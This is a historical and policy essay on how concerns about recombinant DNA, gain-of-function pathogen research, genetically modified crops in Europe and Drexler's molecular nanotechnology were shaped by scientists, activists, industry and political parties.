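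In the summer of 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Afterwards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about 80 people discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. The obvious host for the hybrid DNA was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If altered bacteria escaped from a laboratory and settled in people, they might spread cancer, so Berg put off inserting the DNA into *E. coli*.

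By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing much easier, and *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of those using it were biochemists, who had less experience with biological hazards than microbiologists did. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a July 1974 letter in which Berg and other prominent biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The letter, quoted in *Trust in Science*, warned of infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance". The original concern was therefore that an altered microbe would accidentally escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

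### What Asilomar decided and left out

About 150 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *CRISPR as agent* calls the meeting's four levels of physical containment its most significant outcome. The scientists also recommended biological containment, using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to rule out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

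The organizers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological weapons off the agenda. They expected the subject to cause alarm and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it (South Seattle Emerald, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, 2025). The treaty did not take effect until a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). The Soviet Union had signed it but was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA.

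Ethics and commerce got little more attention. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, wrote that the meeting had concentrated "on the means, not the ends". *Spineless again*, a newsletter from Biosafety Now, which wants stricter control of pathogen research, quotes an email from another historian, Susan Wright. She argued that the meeting was designed to support an earlier decision to let the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, write voluntary rules, and that the organizers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Stanford had applied for a patent on gene splicing three months before the meeting. But the narrow agenda made it possible to agree on safety rules in four days.

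In June 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines, which graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. P3 laboratories kept their air pressure low so that air flowed in and not out. A second scale graded the bacteria. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain crippled so that no more than one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a crippled strain that had also passed tests in animals and people. Scientists could trade one kind of protection for the other. Cloning random fragments of monkey DNA, for example, required either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money.

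### Science for the People, Cambridge and Rifkin

Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists that grew out of opposition to the Vietnam War, tried to broaden the argument. Its members sent an open letter to the Asilomar meeting, objecting that biologists were judging the hazards of their own work and asking that laboratory workers and the public take part. Some members had just campaigned against a Harvard study that screened newborn boys for an extra Y chromosome, which a few researchers had linked to crime. They feared that genetic explanations would divert blame from social conditions, and better containment would not address that concern.

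The dispute over recombinant DNA reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1976, after Harvard proposed building a P3 laboratory there. Harvard biologists Ruth Hubbard and George Wald opposed the plan, as did the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years. The council obtained a temporary halt to the riskier work and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards.

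The council adopted most of that advice in February 1977. Its ordinance applied the federal guidelines to every laboratory in the city, including private ones, which the NIH had no power to regulate. The city's old feud with its university had produced a stricter version of the rules the biologists wanted, but the ordinance did little for Science for the People's larger program.

Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had previously campaigned against corporate power, moved further from the original concern. In March 1977 his supporters interrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum by singing "We shall not be cloned". His book *Who Should Play God?*, written with Ted Howard and published that year, focused on eugenics and the corporate ownership of life. In 1983 Rifkin sued to stop an outdoor test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, and won a delay. He sued under the same environmental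 law that opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactor had used.

### Why federal law failed

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, most of them in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate all such research, whoever paid for it. Universities wanted a single federal standard that would override ordinances like Cambridge's, and environmental groups wanted cities to remain free to set stricter rules. The American Society for Microbiology organized scientists to lobby against the stronger bills.

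In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not turn it into an epidemic germ. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. That same year, the young company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria, which gave legislators an economic reason not to regulate the industry.

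Recombinant DNA comes close to meeting the test for a danger that proved small. Reassuring evidence appeared before interest collapsed, and several of the scientists who had raised the alarm, including Berg and James Watson, concluded that they had overestimated the risk. Wright's history of the period disputes part of this account, arguing that the Falmouth consensus covered only epidemics and that some participants still worried about harm to laboratory workers and about genes spreading to hardier bacteria. The evidence also concerned a weak strain of *E. coli*, and did not show whether it was safe to alter a germ that was already deadly.

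Activists turned to farming and modified food, but professionals continued to oversee laboratory hazards. The NIH guidelines required each institution to have a biosafety committee, and these committees kept reviewing experiments for decades without the support of an activist movement. In August 2026, the NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards.

### Bird flu and the experts' rules

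In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from person to person. Supporters of the work said it would show which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the new virus could escape and start a pandemic. As in 1974, the researchers agreed to pause their work. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that new government rules followed in February 2013, a month after the work resumed.

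Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger trait. Much of it is harmless. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small part that might create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 strengthened the critics' case. One may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group, which called for curtailing the riskiest experiments, and another group of scientists organized to defend the experiments. That October the Obama administration paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The first Trump administration ended the pause in 2017 but required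 a health department panel to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest proposals.

Hardly anyone outside science took part in these decisions, and the resulting oversight was weak. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Funding agencies decided which projects the panel saw, and it never saw the American-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

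### COVID-19 gives the issue to the right

COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, but the possibility of a leak changed the politics of laboratory safety.

The biosecurity board began discussing reforms in January 2020 but suspended the discussions to work on the pandemic, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times. The pandemic also influenced what the board recommended. Because COVID-19 did enormous damage while killing only a small fraction of the people it infected, the board proposed reviewing research on more than the deadliest germs. The Biden administration issued new rules in May 2024 that were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave them an A minus in an interview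 with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) but regretted how little the public would learn about risky projects. Other specialists, whose views the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarized, called the rules the most robust in the world and asked Congress to extend them to privately funded work.

Republicans focused the story on particular people and institutions. Anthony Fauci had run the institute that funded much American pathogen research, and had become the public face of the government's advice on masks and closures. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused him of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, which Fauci denied. The accusation suited a party that already distrusted public health officials and wanted to confront China. It also offered someone specific to blame, a feature Ketelaars found in frames that resonate with protesters. In a YouGov poll of March 2023, about half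 of Democrats thought the virus had come from a laboratory, as did 85 percent of Republicans, but Republican politicians made the issue their own. The AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) describes a Republican-led hearing in July 2026 at which he declined to answer dozens of questions.

### The 2025 order and its results

President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) on May 5, one day before the Biden rules were due to take effect. In the order he accused the Biden administration of "recklessness" but did not mention that his own first administration had lifted the 2014 pause. He ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a permanent policy, which took almost 15 months.

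The suspension went badly. In July 2025 the NIH halted 40 projects, almost none of which involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for virology had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their riskiest projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. Twelve fell under a clause about making germs resistant to treatment, although scientists often study resistant bacteria to find better drugs. The NIH also dismissed two advisers who had favored strict rules.

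The U.S. government released its permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 28, 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Research that might have such an outcome needs a recommendation from a single federal review body. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

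Little of the policy was operating by late 2026. In mid-November, the projects that the NIH had flagged were still paused until the agency issued its own requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. More had happened on the part of the order that covers companies that make DNA for customers. On November 13 the NIH told grant recipients that from July 2027 they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow new federal screening rules, which are meant to keep dangerous sequences from people who would misuse them.

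Biosecurity specialists have mixed views. In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, welcomed the plans for DNA screening and tighter oversight in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but warned that a poorly defined pause could stop large areas of research. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the final policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage infectious disease research generally. An officer of the American Society for Microbiology argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead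 of banning research. The society represents people whose grants are at stake, and the GAO found no broad agreement on how far the riskiest experiments had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

### Did a partisan owner help?

The pandemic had already led to tighter rules under Biden, so Republicans can claim credit only for what they added. The 2026 policy makes two further changes that critics had long wanted. It bans the most dangerous work, which the Biden rules allowed case by case, and it moves the main review from the individual funding agencies to a new body. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous. If the government enforces these provisions, they will serve the original concern better than anything the experts obtained by themselves between 2011 and 2024.

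The party's other aims also shaped the policy. Trump's 2025 order told agencies to stop funding research in China and other "countries of concern" if it could reasonably pose a threat. The final policy drops that condition and bans federal money for all life sciences research there, so a harmless study of plant roots in China cannot get federal money, while a risky virus experiment in Wisconsin may go to review. This provision has more to do with rivalry with China than with escaped microbes. Ebright had feared in 2025 that the administration would restrict research only in such countries, but the policy also includes a domestic ban.

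By taking up the issue, Republicans therefore both advanced the original concern and distorted it. Most of the progress has yet to be put into practice, but some harm came early, as the Biden rules never took effect and tuberculosis researchers lost grants. A later president could also withdraw the policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one. Bills introduced in 2025 would establish an independent board by law, but Congress had not passed any of them when the policy was released. Trump's order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on privately funded research, but the final policy leaves the matter to a working group. A company that takes no federal money can still do many of the experiments that the policy bans. The Cambridge council closed this gap within its own city limits in 1977.

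## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering a plant's DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species. The first GM plants appeared in the early 1980s, by which time most biologists had stopped worrying about gene splicing in bacteria. But the precautions agreed at Asilomar depended on keeping altered organisms indoors, and crops have to grow in fields. Ecologists asked whether a modified plant might become a weed, pass its new genes to wild relatives or kill harmless insects. In 1989 a committee of the Ecological Society of America described these risks and advised regulators to judge a plant by its traits rather than by the method used to make it.

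Other critics objected on economic grounds. They feared that a few large companies would come to control what farmers planted, especially in poor countries. *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro's history of the movement against GM crops, traces this objection to a small international network of activists who had worked on hunger, farming and the ownership of seeds. Both the ecological and the economic objections existed before there was a mass movement.

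### From indifference to a halt

Few Europeans took an interest in genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1980s. West Germany was the exception, because the Greens campaigned against genetic engineering in parliament, which passed a law on it in 1990. The same year, the European Community adopted common rules requiring companies to get permission before testing or selling a GM crop. Many officials and companies hoped these rules would prevent opposition, as Marris, Wynne and colleagues report in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). In 1996 two British supermarket chains were selling tomato paste labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well.

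In March 1996 the British health minister announced that people might have caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Two weeks later the European Commission authorized imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. The first shipments arrived that November, mixed with ordinary soya, and Greenpeace began a campaign across Europe. The French newspaper Libération ran the front-page headline "Beware of mad soya!", although soya had nothing to do with BSE. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and newspapers soon discussed human cloning.

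European governments added to the confusion when the Swiss company Novartis sought to sell Bt176, a maize modified to resist insects. When EU ministers met in June 1996, France was the only one of 15 countries prepared to vote for it, but the Commission authorized it anyway in December. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned it early in 1997, though Italy soon lifted its ban. France, despite its earlier support, refused to let its own farmers grow the maize. A new French government allowed cultivation in November 1997, but the country's highest administrative court suspended the permission in September 1998. Marris and colleagues conclude that in France these contradictory decisions at first did more to cause public disquiet than to respond to it.

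British supermarkets acted against GM food before the government did. Iceland, a small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, stopped using GM ingredients in March 1998. That August the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats, a claim based on experiments the Royal Society later judged badly flawed. In February 1999 other scientists publicly protested his employer's treatment of him, and newspapers covered GM food for months. By July most large British food retailers had followed Iceland. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) attributes their decision less to safety than to fear of losing customers to competitors.

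The EU approved no new GM products after April 1998. On June 25, 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes among EU governments, enough to deny any product the majority it needed. The Commission could still have approved crops without that majority, as it had with Bt176, but it no longer tried. By then, Greens ran the environment ministries of France, Italy and Germany. The World Trade Organization later found that an effective moratorium lasted from June 1999 to August 2003, according to GMWatch's *Europeans still largely oppose GMOs says new report* (2006).

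Public opinion had turned against GM food quickly. Gaskell used Eurobarometer, the EU's regular poll, and counted people as opponents if they called GM food useless, risky and morally unacceptable and did not want it encouraged. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of opponents rose from 39 to 53 percent across the EU. It rose from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 53 percent in Britain, and by ten points or more in most other countries. But in 1999 the share was still only 25 percent in the Netherlands and 30 percent in Spain.

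These figures leave out everyone who skipped a question or gave a less common mix of answers. Among all respondents, the share of opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while the share who supported GM food, whether or not they saw a risk in it, fell from 32 to 21 percent.

### Ecology, choice and the peasant

Environmental groups warned about weeds, insects and the escape of genes into wild plants, but the public cared less about these risks. Gaskell found Europeans neutral about GM crops but clearly against GM food, and concluded that safety and choice mattered more to them than ecology. Greenpeace adapted its campaign to these concerns. In France it asked why nobody had given consumers a choice, and it published blacklists of food brands, a method that mostly consumer organizations had used before.

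Consumer groups demanded labels, which the EU began to require in 1997. In Italy, farmers' unions joined environmental and consumer groups, and the argument was largely about protecting traditional foods and less about safety. Britain's Five Year Freeze campaign brought radical environmentalists together with the Townswomen's Guild, a very traditional women's organization. A halt served each group's aims, so they did not need to agree on what was wrong with GM food.

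The Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union that had opposed industrial agriculture since its founding in 1987, took the issue furthest from ecology. In *Food, Farms, and Solidarity*, an anthropologist's study of the union, Heller (2013) stresses that producers led its campaign, whereas consumers led most allied movements. In January 1998, union members broke into a Novartis warehouse in southwestern France and spoiled a stock of GM maize seed. At first the union, like other opponents, talked mainly about risk. Heller explains that this put farmers in a weak position because scientists were the experts on risk. The union then began to talk about *savoir-faire*, the practical knowledge of people who work the land, which made peasants the experts on what GM seed would do to farming.

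The Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union, also connected genetically modified seeds to world trade. In August 1999 the sheep farmer José Bové led protesters in partly dismantling a McDonald's under construction in Millau. The United States had just put a heavy tariff on Roquefort cheese because the EU refused to import American beef treated with hormones. Bové became a national celebrity, and later that year he went to Seattle for the protests against the World Trade Organization. By the time its *Against GMO* (2001) appeared, the union was publishing its case in the newsletter of Attac, an association that campaigns for a tax on financial transactions.

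The union had made GM crops part of its existing opposition to industrial farming. Scientific tests that could settle whether Bt maize harmed butterflies could not resolve that objection. The activists whom Schurman and Munro describe had already been making the economic complaint for years, so the union's members did not invent it.

### Who gained from the restrictions

The bootleggers-and-Baptists model suggests that someone profited from the European halt, as the economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman argued in "The Political Economy of Agricultural Biotechnology Policies" (2009). Insect-resistant crops reduce demand for insecticide, and European companies were strong in farm chemicals, while American companies led in GM seed. European farmers also had reason to fear cheaper imports, and environmental organizations gained supporters from a popular campaign. On this account,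 public anxiety only partly explains European policy, because restriction also protected established interests.

Charlie Harrison, who in 2023 studied the protests for lessons about AI, found no decisive alliance of environmentalists and protectionists. In his account, campaigners defeated an industry that wanted GM crops approved, and the farmers who joined them had motives besides money. Harrison has taken part in protests about AI, so he has some stake in showing that protest works, but the record supports his account of the industry. A Swiss company developed Bt176, and the British company Zeneca developed the GM tomato. Both had large pesticide businesses, and they would hardly have spent years seeking approval for GM products if they had wanted them kept out of Europe.

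The economists' claims about who benefited once the halt was in place are better supported. Organic growers and sellers of GM-free food gained a market, which gave them a reason to keep the rules even after the protests ended. Supermarkets also acted for commercial reasons, but only after they saw what their customers wanted. Schurman and Munro attribute much of the movement's success to the structure of the food business. A few chains dominated British grocery sales and sold much of their food under their own names, so they had reputations to protect. Activists therefore did not need a secret ally in the pesticide industry. Once they frightened one chain, they could count on its rivals to follow, and the chains' suppliers had to find non-GM ingredients.

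### Whose concerns were they?

The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues found that ordinary people had political concerns of their own about genetically modified crops. This counts against the view that greens or farmers captured the issue, which implies that the public was worried about a physical risk and that organizations added the politics. Between September 1998 and October 1999, the researchers held 55 group discussions in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. They also interviewed officials, companies and campaigners about what the public thought, and compared their answers with the discussions.

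The people in the groups knew little about genetics, but most of their worries did not come from misunderstanding it. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who had decided to develop it, and who would be responsible if it did harm. They based their doubts on what they had seen companies and regulators do before. They considered BSE a typical example of how such institutions behave, whereas officials tended to believe that it had destroyed the public's trust. Participants assumed that nobody could predict every effect of a new technology and distrusted experts who denied this, but they did not demand zero risk.

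Marris and colleagues were well placed to test whether campaigners had planted these ideas, because Spain had almost no public controversy over GM crops, while in Britain the controversy grew sharply between two rounds of discussions. Yet people made much the same arguments in all five countries, and the arguments in Britain barely changed after months of alarming news. The researchers had expected large differences. They acknowledge that their shared discussion guide might have produced some of the similarity, although it left people free to raise other subjects.

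Survey evidence supports much of this account. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, divided Eurobarometer's respondents by whether they saw benefits and risks in GM food:

| Respondents who saw ... | Share of sample | What they thought of GM food |
|---|---|---|
| risk but no benefit | 62% | 83% opposed it |
| both risk and benefit | 18% | 52% wanted it encouraged |
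| benefit but no risk | 14% | 81% wanted it encouraged |
| neither | 6% | left out of the analysis |

About half of the people who saw both a risk and a benefit still wanted GM food encouraged. Across the seven uses of biotechnology in the survey, judgments of usefulness and morality predicted support much better than judgments of risk did. Trust also mattered, since among people who saw a benefit, those who thought government, industry and shops were doing a good job were less likely to see a risk as well. Better information about safety would therefore have changed fewer minds than the industry hoped. A weakness of this evidence is that people who dislike a product for some other reason may also say it has no benefits.

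In the surveys, 81 percent of Greeks with a clear view opposed GM food, compared with only 25 percent of the Dutch. If people had similar worries everywhere, those worries cannot explain the difference. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts, may have turned Greek opinion against GM food. Most participants in the discussion groups were ambivalent. The most likely explanation for both the survey and group findings is that people had their own reasons for doubt, and that campaigns and events influenced how many of them moved from doubt to opposition.

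Wynne's team thought that campaigners also misunderstood the public. Some environmental groups demanded proof of zero risk, which the participants considered impossible. Consumer groups and officials treated labels as a way for individuals to avoid a product. The participants also wanted labels so that they could boycott companies whose conduct they disliked, and so that researchers could trace any harm later. On labeling, the organizations took the public's concern to be narrower than it was.

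Bauer and Gaskell, in *Biotechnology*, similarly treat resistance as a signal that something is going wrong with a technology rather than as a fault in the public. The focus groups support the narrower claim that something was wrong with the institutions, and a badly governed technology may still be safe. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no evidence that food from the GM crops then on sale was less safe to eat than other food.

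### What the halt did

In 2018 farmers in the EU grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, nearly all in Spain and Portugal, while American farmers grew more than 70 million hectares. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal feed, and the meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no GM label. The halt kept most GM plants out of European fields, as the ecologists who gave the warnings might have wanted, but European demand helps pay for growing them in North and South America.

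When approvals resumed in 2004, stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM food were in force. Since 2015, national governments have also been able to ban cultivation of EU-approved GM crops, and more than half soon did. They may cite social or economic reasons for a ban as well as ecological ones.

The coalition's effect on research was mixed. In 1998 Britain's official conservation agency, English Nature, asked for a pause in commercial planting because it feared for farmland wildlife. The government and the industry agreed to wait while researchers compared GM and ordinary crops on more than 200 fields. In 2003 the researchers reported that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, bees and butterflies than ordinary fields, because the weedkiller used with the GM plants worked so well, while GM maize fields had more. The trials properly tested English Nature's concern, and the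 public outcry had given ministers a strong reason to wait for the results.

In France, by contrast, activists tore up GM trial plots and used their court cases for publicity. Most of the plots belonged to public scientists and were officially meant to assess risk. The number of new field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Much of the decline probably came from the halt, which left companies with little reason to test crops they could not sell. But destroying the experiments also made it harder to find out how large the risk was, and this is the clearest case of crowding out in the European campaign.

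### Golden Rice

The European argument also affected golden rice, a crop meant for Asia. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus of Zurich and Peter Beyer of Freiburg announced that they had modified rice to make beta-carotene, which makes the grains yellow and which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. Public bodies and the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for most of the research, though the company Syngenta later acquired commercial rights.

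Marris and colleagues observed that promoters were using Golden Rice to make GM products in general more acceptable, and that opponents attacked it because they feared this might work. In 2001 Greenpeace calculated that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That was a reasonable criticism of the first version. In 2005 Syngenta's scientists published a new version with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene, but Greenpeace remained opposed. Participants in Wynne's focus groups liked the idea of crops that would help the poor, but thought companies were using that idea as a marketing ploy.

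The best-known estimate of the losses from delaying Golden Rice comes from the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman. Zilberman also co-wrote the argument about who gained from European policy. In 2014 they calculated that not approving the rice over the previous decade was justified only if India's government believed it carried costs of at least $199 million a year. They estimated that the delay had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone.

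Those figures depend on the rice having been ready for farmers in the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, pointing out that breeders were still struggling to put the trait into local varieties without reducing their yields. If so, much of the delay had technical causes, and opponents are responsible for only some of the loss. Strict regulation may have slowed the breeding, because developers had to commit early to one version of the inserted gene and then found that it performed badly in the field. No one has separated these causes convincingly.

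Opponents clearly delayed Golden Rice in the Philippines, where activists destroyed a trial plot in 2013. In 2021 the country became the first to approve commercial planting. An appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 after a petition by a farmers' network, Greenpeace and others, citing the lack of scientific agreement on whether the rice was safe. Whatever share of the harm the opponents caused fell on poor children in Asia, who had no part in European arguments about soya.

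### New techniques, new law

Two newer techniques can produce plants that conventional breeders might eventually have obtained. *Targeted mutagenesis*, a form of gene editing, changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, while *cisgenesis* adds a gene from a plant with which it could have crossbred. In 2018, in a case brought by the Confédération Paysanne and other groups, the EU's highest court ruled that plants from new mutagenesis techniques fell under the GMO rules. Older methods, which use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, remained exempt.

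On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a law that reverses much of this. *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (European Parliament, 2026) describes the law's two categories. Category 1 plants have limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and they are exempt from most GMO rules. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorization and labels, and countries may ban their cultivation.

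A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1, however small the change to its DNA. Monsanto's soya and Novartis's maize had these traits, and the British field trials had found that the weedkillers farmers used with herbicide-tolerant crops harmed wildlife. The exclusion also follows part of the ecologists' 1989 advice, which was to consider what a plant does and not only how scientists made it.

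The law does less to protect consumers' right to choose. Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not. Shoppers who want to avoid it can buy organic, since the law bans plants of both categories from organic production. The law addresses corporate control of seed, the economic concern of the 1980s, with a voluntary code of conduct on patents, an expert group and a study of how patents affect breeders. Companies applying for category 1 status must declare relevant patents but may keep them.

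Opponents now stress these losses. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement accusing the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. In October 2026, GMWatch's *Review 606* acknowledged that the industry had won deregulation of newer techniques, first in Britain and then in the EU, while the restrictions on older GM crops had survived.

The coalition has also changed since 1999. In September 2026, Slovakia asked the EU's highest court to annul the law, after more than 300 organizations, experts and public figures had called for a challenge, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, is a left-wing nationalist and not an ally of the Greens. A German organic breeding association and others filed a separate case with the support of what GMWatch calls a broad coalition, including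 food processors and traders, who have built businesses on being GM-free. The law took effect in July 2026, but the European Commission will keep applying the old rules to gene-edited plants until July 17, 2028.

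## Nanotechnology and the disappearance of the self-replicating machine

Nanotechnology means working with matter at the scale of individual molecules, measured in nanometers, or billionths of a meter. Most products sold under the name today, such as some sunscreens and paints, contain very small particles. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler meant something far more ambitious when he made the word famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and the dangers he described have almost disappeared from politics.

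Drexler proposed *molecular manufacturing*, which would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time. Tiny robots called assemblers would hold reactive molecules in position until they bonded, and the same machinery could make a chair, a computer or a rocket engine. A single assembler would be too slow, because a gram of carbon contains about 50,000 billion billion atoms. At a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build more assemblers first.

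Drexler imagined a replicator of roughly a billion atoms that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become about 68.7 billion. If they consisted mostly of carbon, they would together weigh only about a milligram. But they would weigh more than a ton after about 18 hours, and more than the Earth after about 38. Drexler added that the chemicals feeding them would have run out long before. The danger was a replicator that could feed on living matter and spread faster than anyone could stop it, a disaster that became known as "grey goo".

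Drexler also worried about deliberate use. A government with assemblers could produce cheap, powerful weapons with unprecedented speed, and its rivals would fear falling behind by even a few months. The original concern therefore included both runaway replication and an arms race.

Drexler wanted the technology and founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for it. The institute's guidelines recommended machines that depended on a fuel not found in nature. Few people outside this circle took much notice until April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about self-replicating machines in *Wired* magazine. In November 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a deadly swarm.

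### From seeds to atoms

ETC Group, a small Canadian organization, was the first campaigning group to take up nanotechnology seriously. It came from farming politics, having worked for years on seeds and corporate power under the name Rural Advancement Foundation International. It had coined the word "terminator" for a technique that made genetically modified seeds sterile. Phillips (2003), in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, credits the resulting outcry with making Monsanto drop its plans to sell the technique.

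ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) covered nanoparticles already in consumer products, molecular manufacturing, and hybrids of living and nonliving material. It reproduced Drexler's doubling passage without his remark about the chemicals running out, but it also included the objections of scientists who thought his machines impossible. ETC Group recommended that molecular manufacturing not go ahead, even in the laboratory, until society had understood and assessed it. This demand addressed both parts of the original concern, since runaway replicators and the new weapons both depended on molecular manufacturing.

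Much of the report was about ownership and inequality. ETC Group argued that industrial revolutions since the Renaissance had at first made the poor poorer, and feared that a few companies would control the basic materials of industry. It also suggested that "green goo", meaning living things altered to do the work of machines, might be a greater risk than grey goo. It listed movements that nanotechnology could bring together, including those concerned with biotechnology, toxic chemicals, workers' rights, food security, disability rights, nuclear power and weapons. ETC Group, the group that had raised the subject with other activists, was openly planning for existing movements to absorb it.

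Two months later, Pat Mooney, ETC Group's executive director, was playing down Drexler's machines. He told Phillips that nobody needed to build a mechanical replicator, because yeast, fungi and rodents could already replicate.

### "Red herrings"

In 2004 Drexler changed his account. "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that self-replicating machines were possible but unnecessary. A "nanofactory" could use tiny conveyor belts and robot arms to join small blocks into larger ones. It would be cheaper and easier to build than a swarm of replicators, and no part of it could escape and multiply.

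ETC Group's *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) discussed the article under the heading "Red Herrings" and collected the headlines that followed it, including the Guardian's "Civilisation safe as nanobot threat fades". ETC Group observed that journalists had completely missed a warning in the article. Drexler and Phoenix considered runaway replication a much less serious risk than somebody using cheap, powerful manufacturing to make non-replicating weapons in "unprecedented quantity". They thought such weapons could lead to an arms race, war, terrorism or oppression, and might destroy more quickly than replicators and be harder to find.

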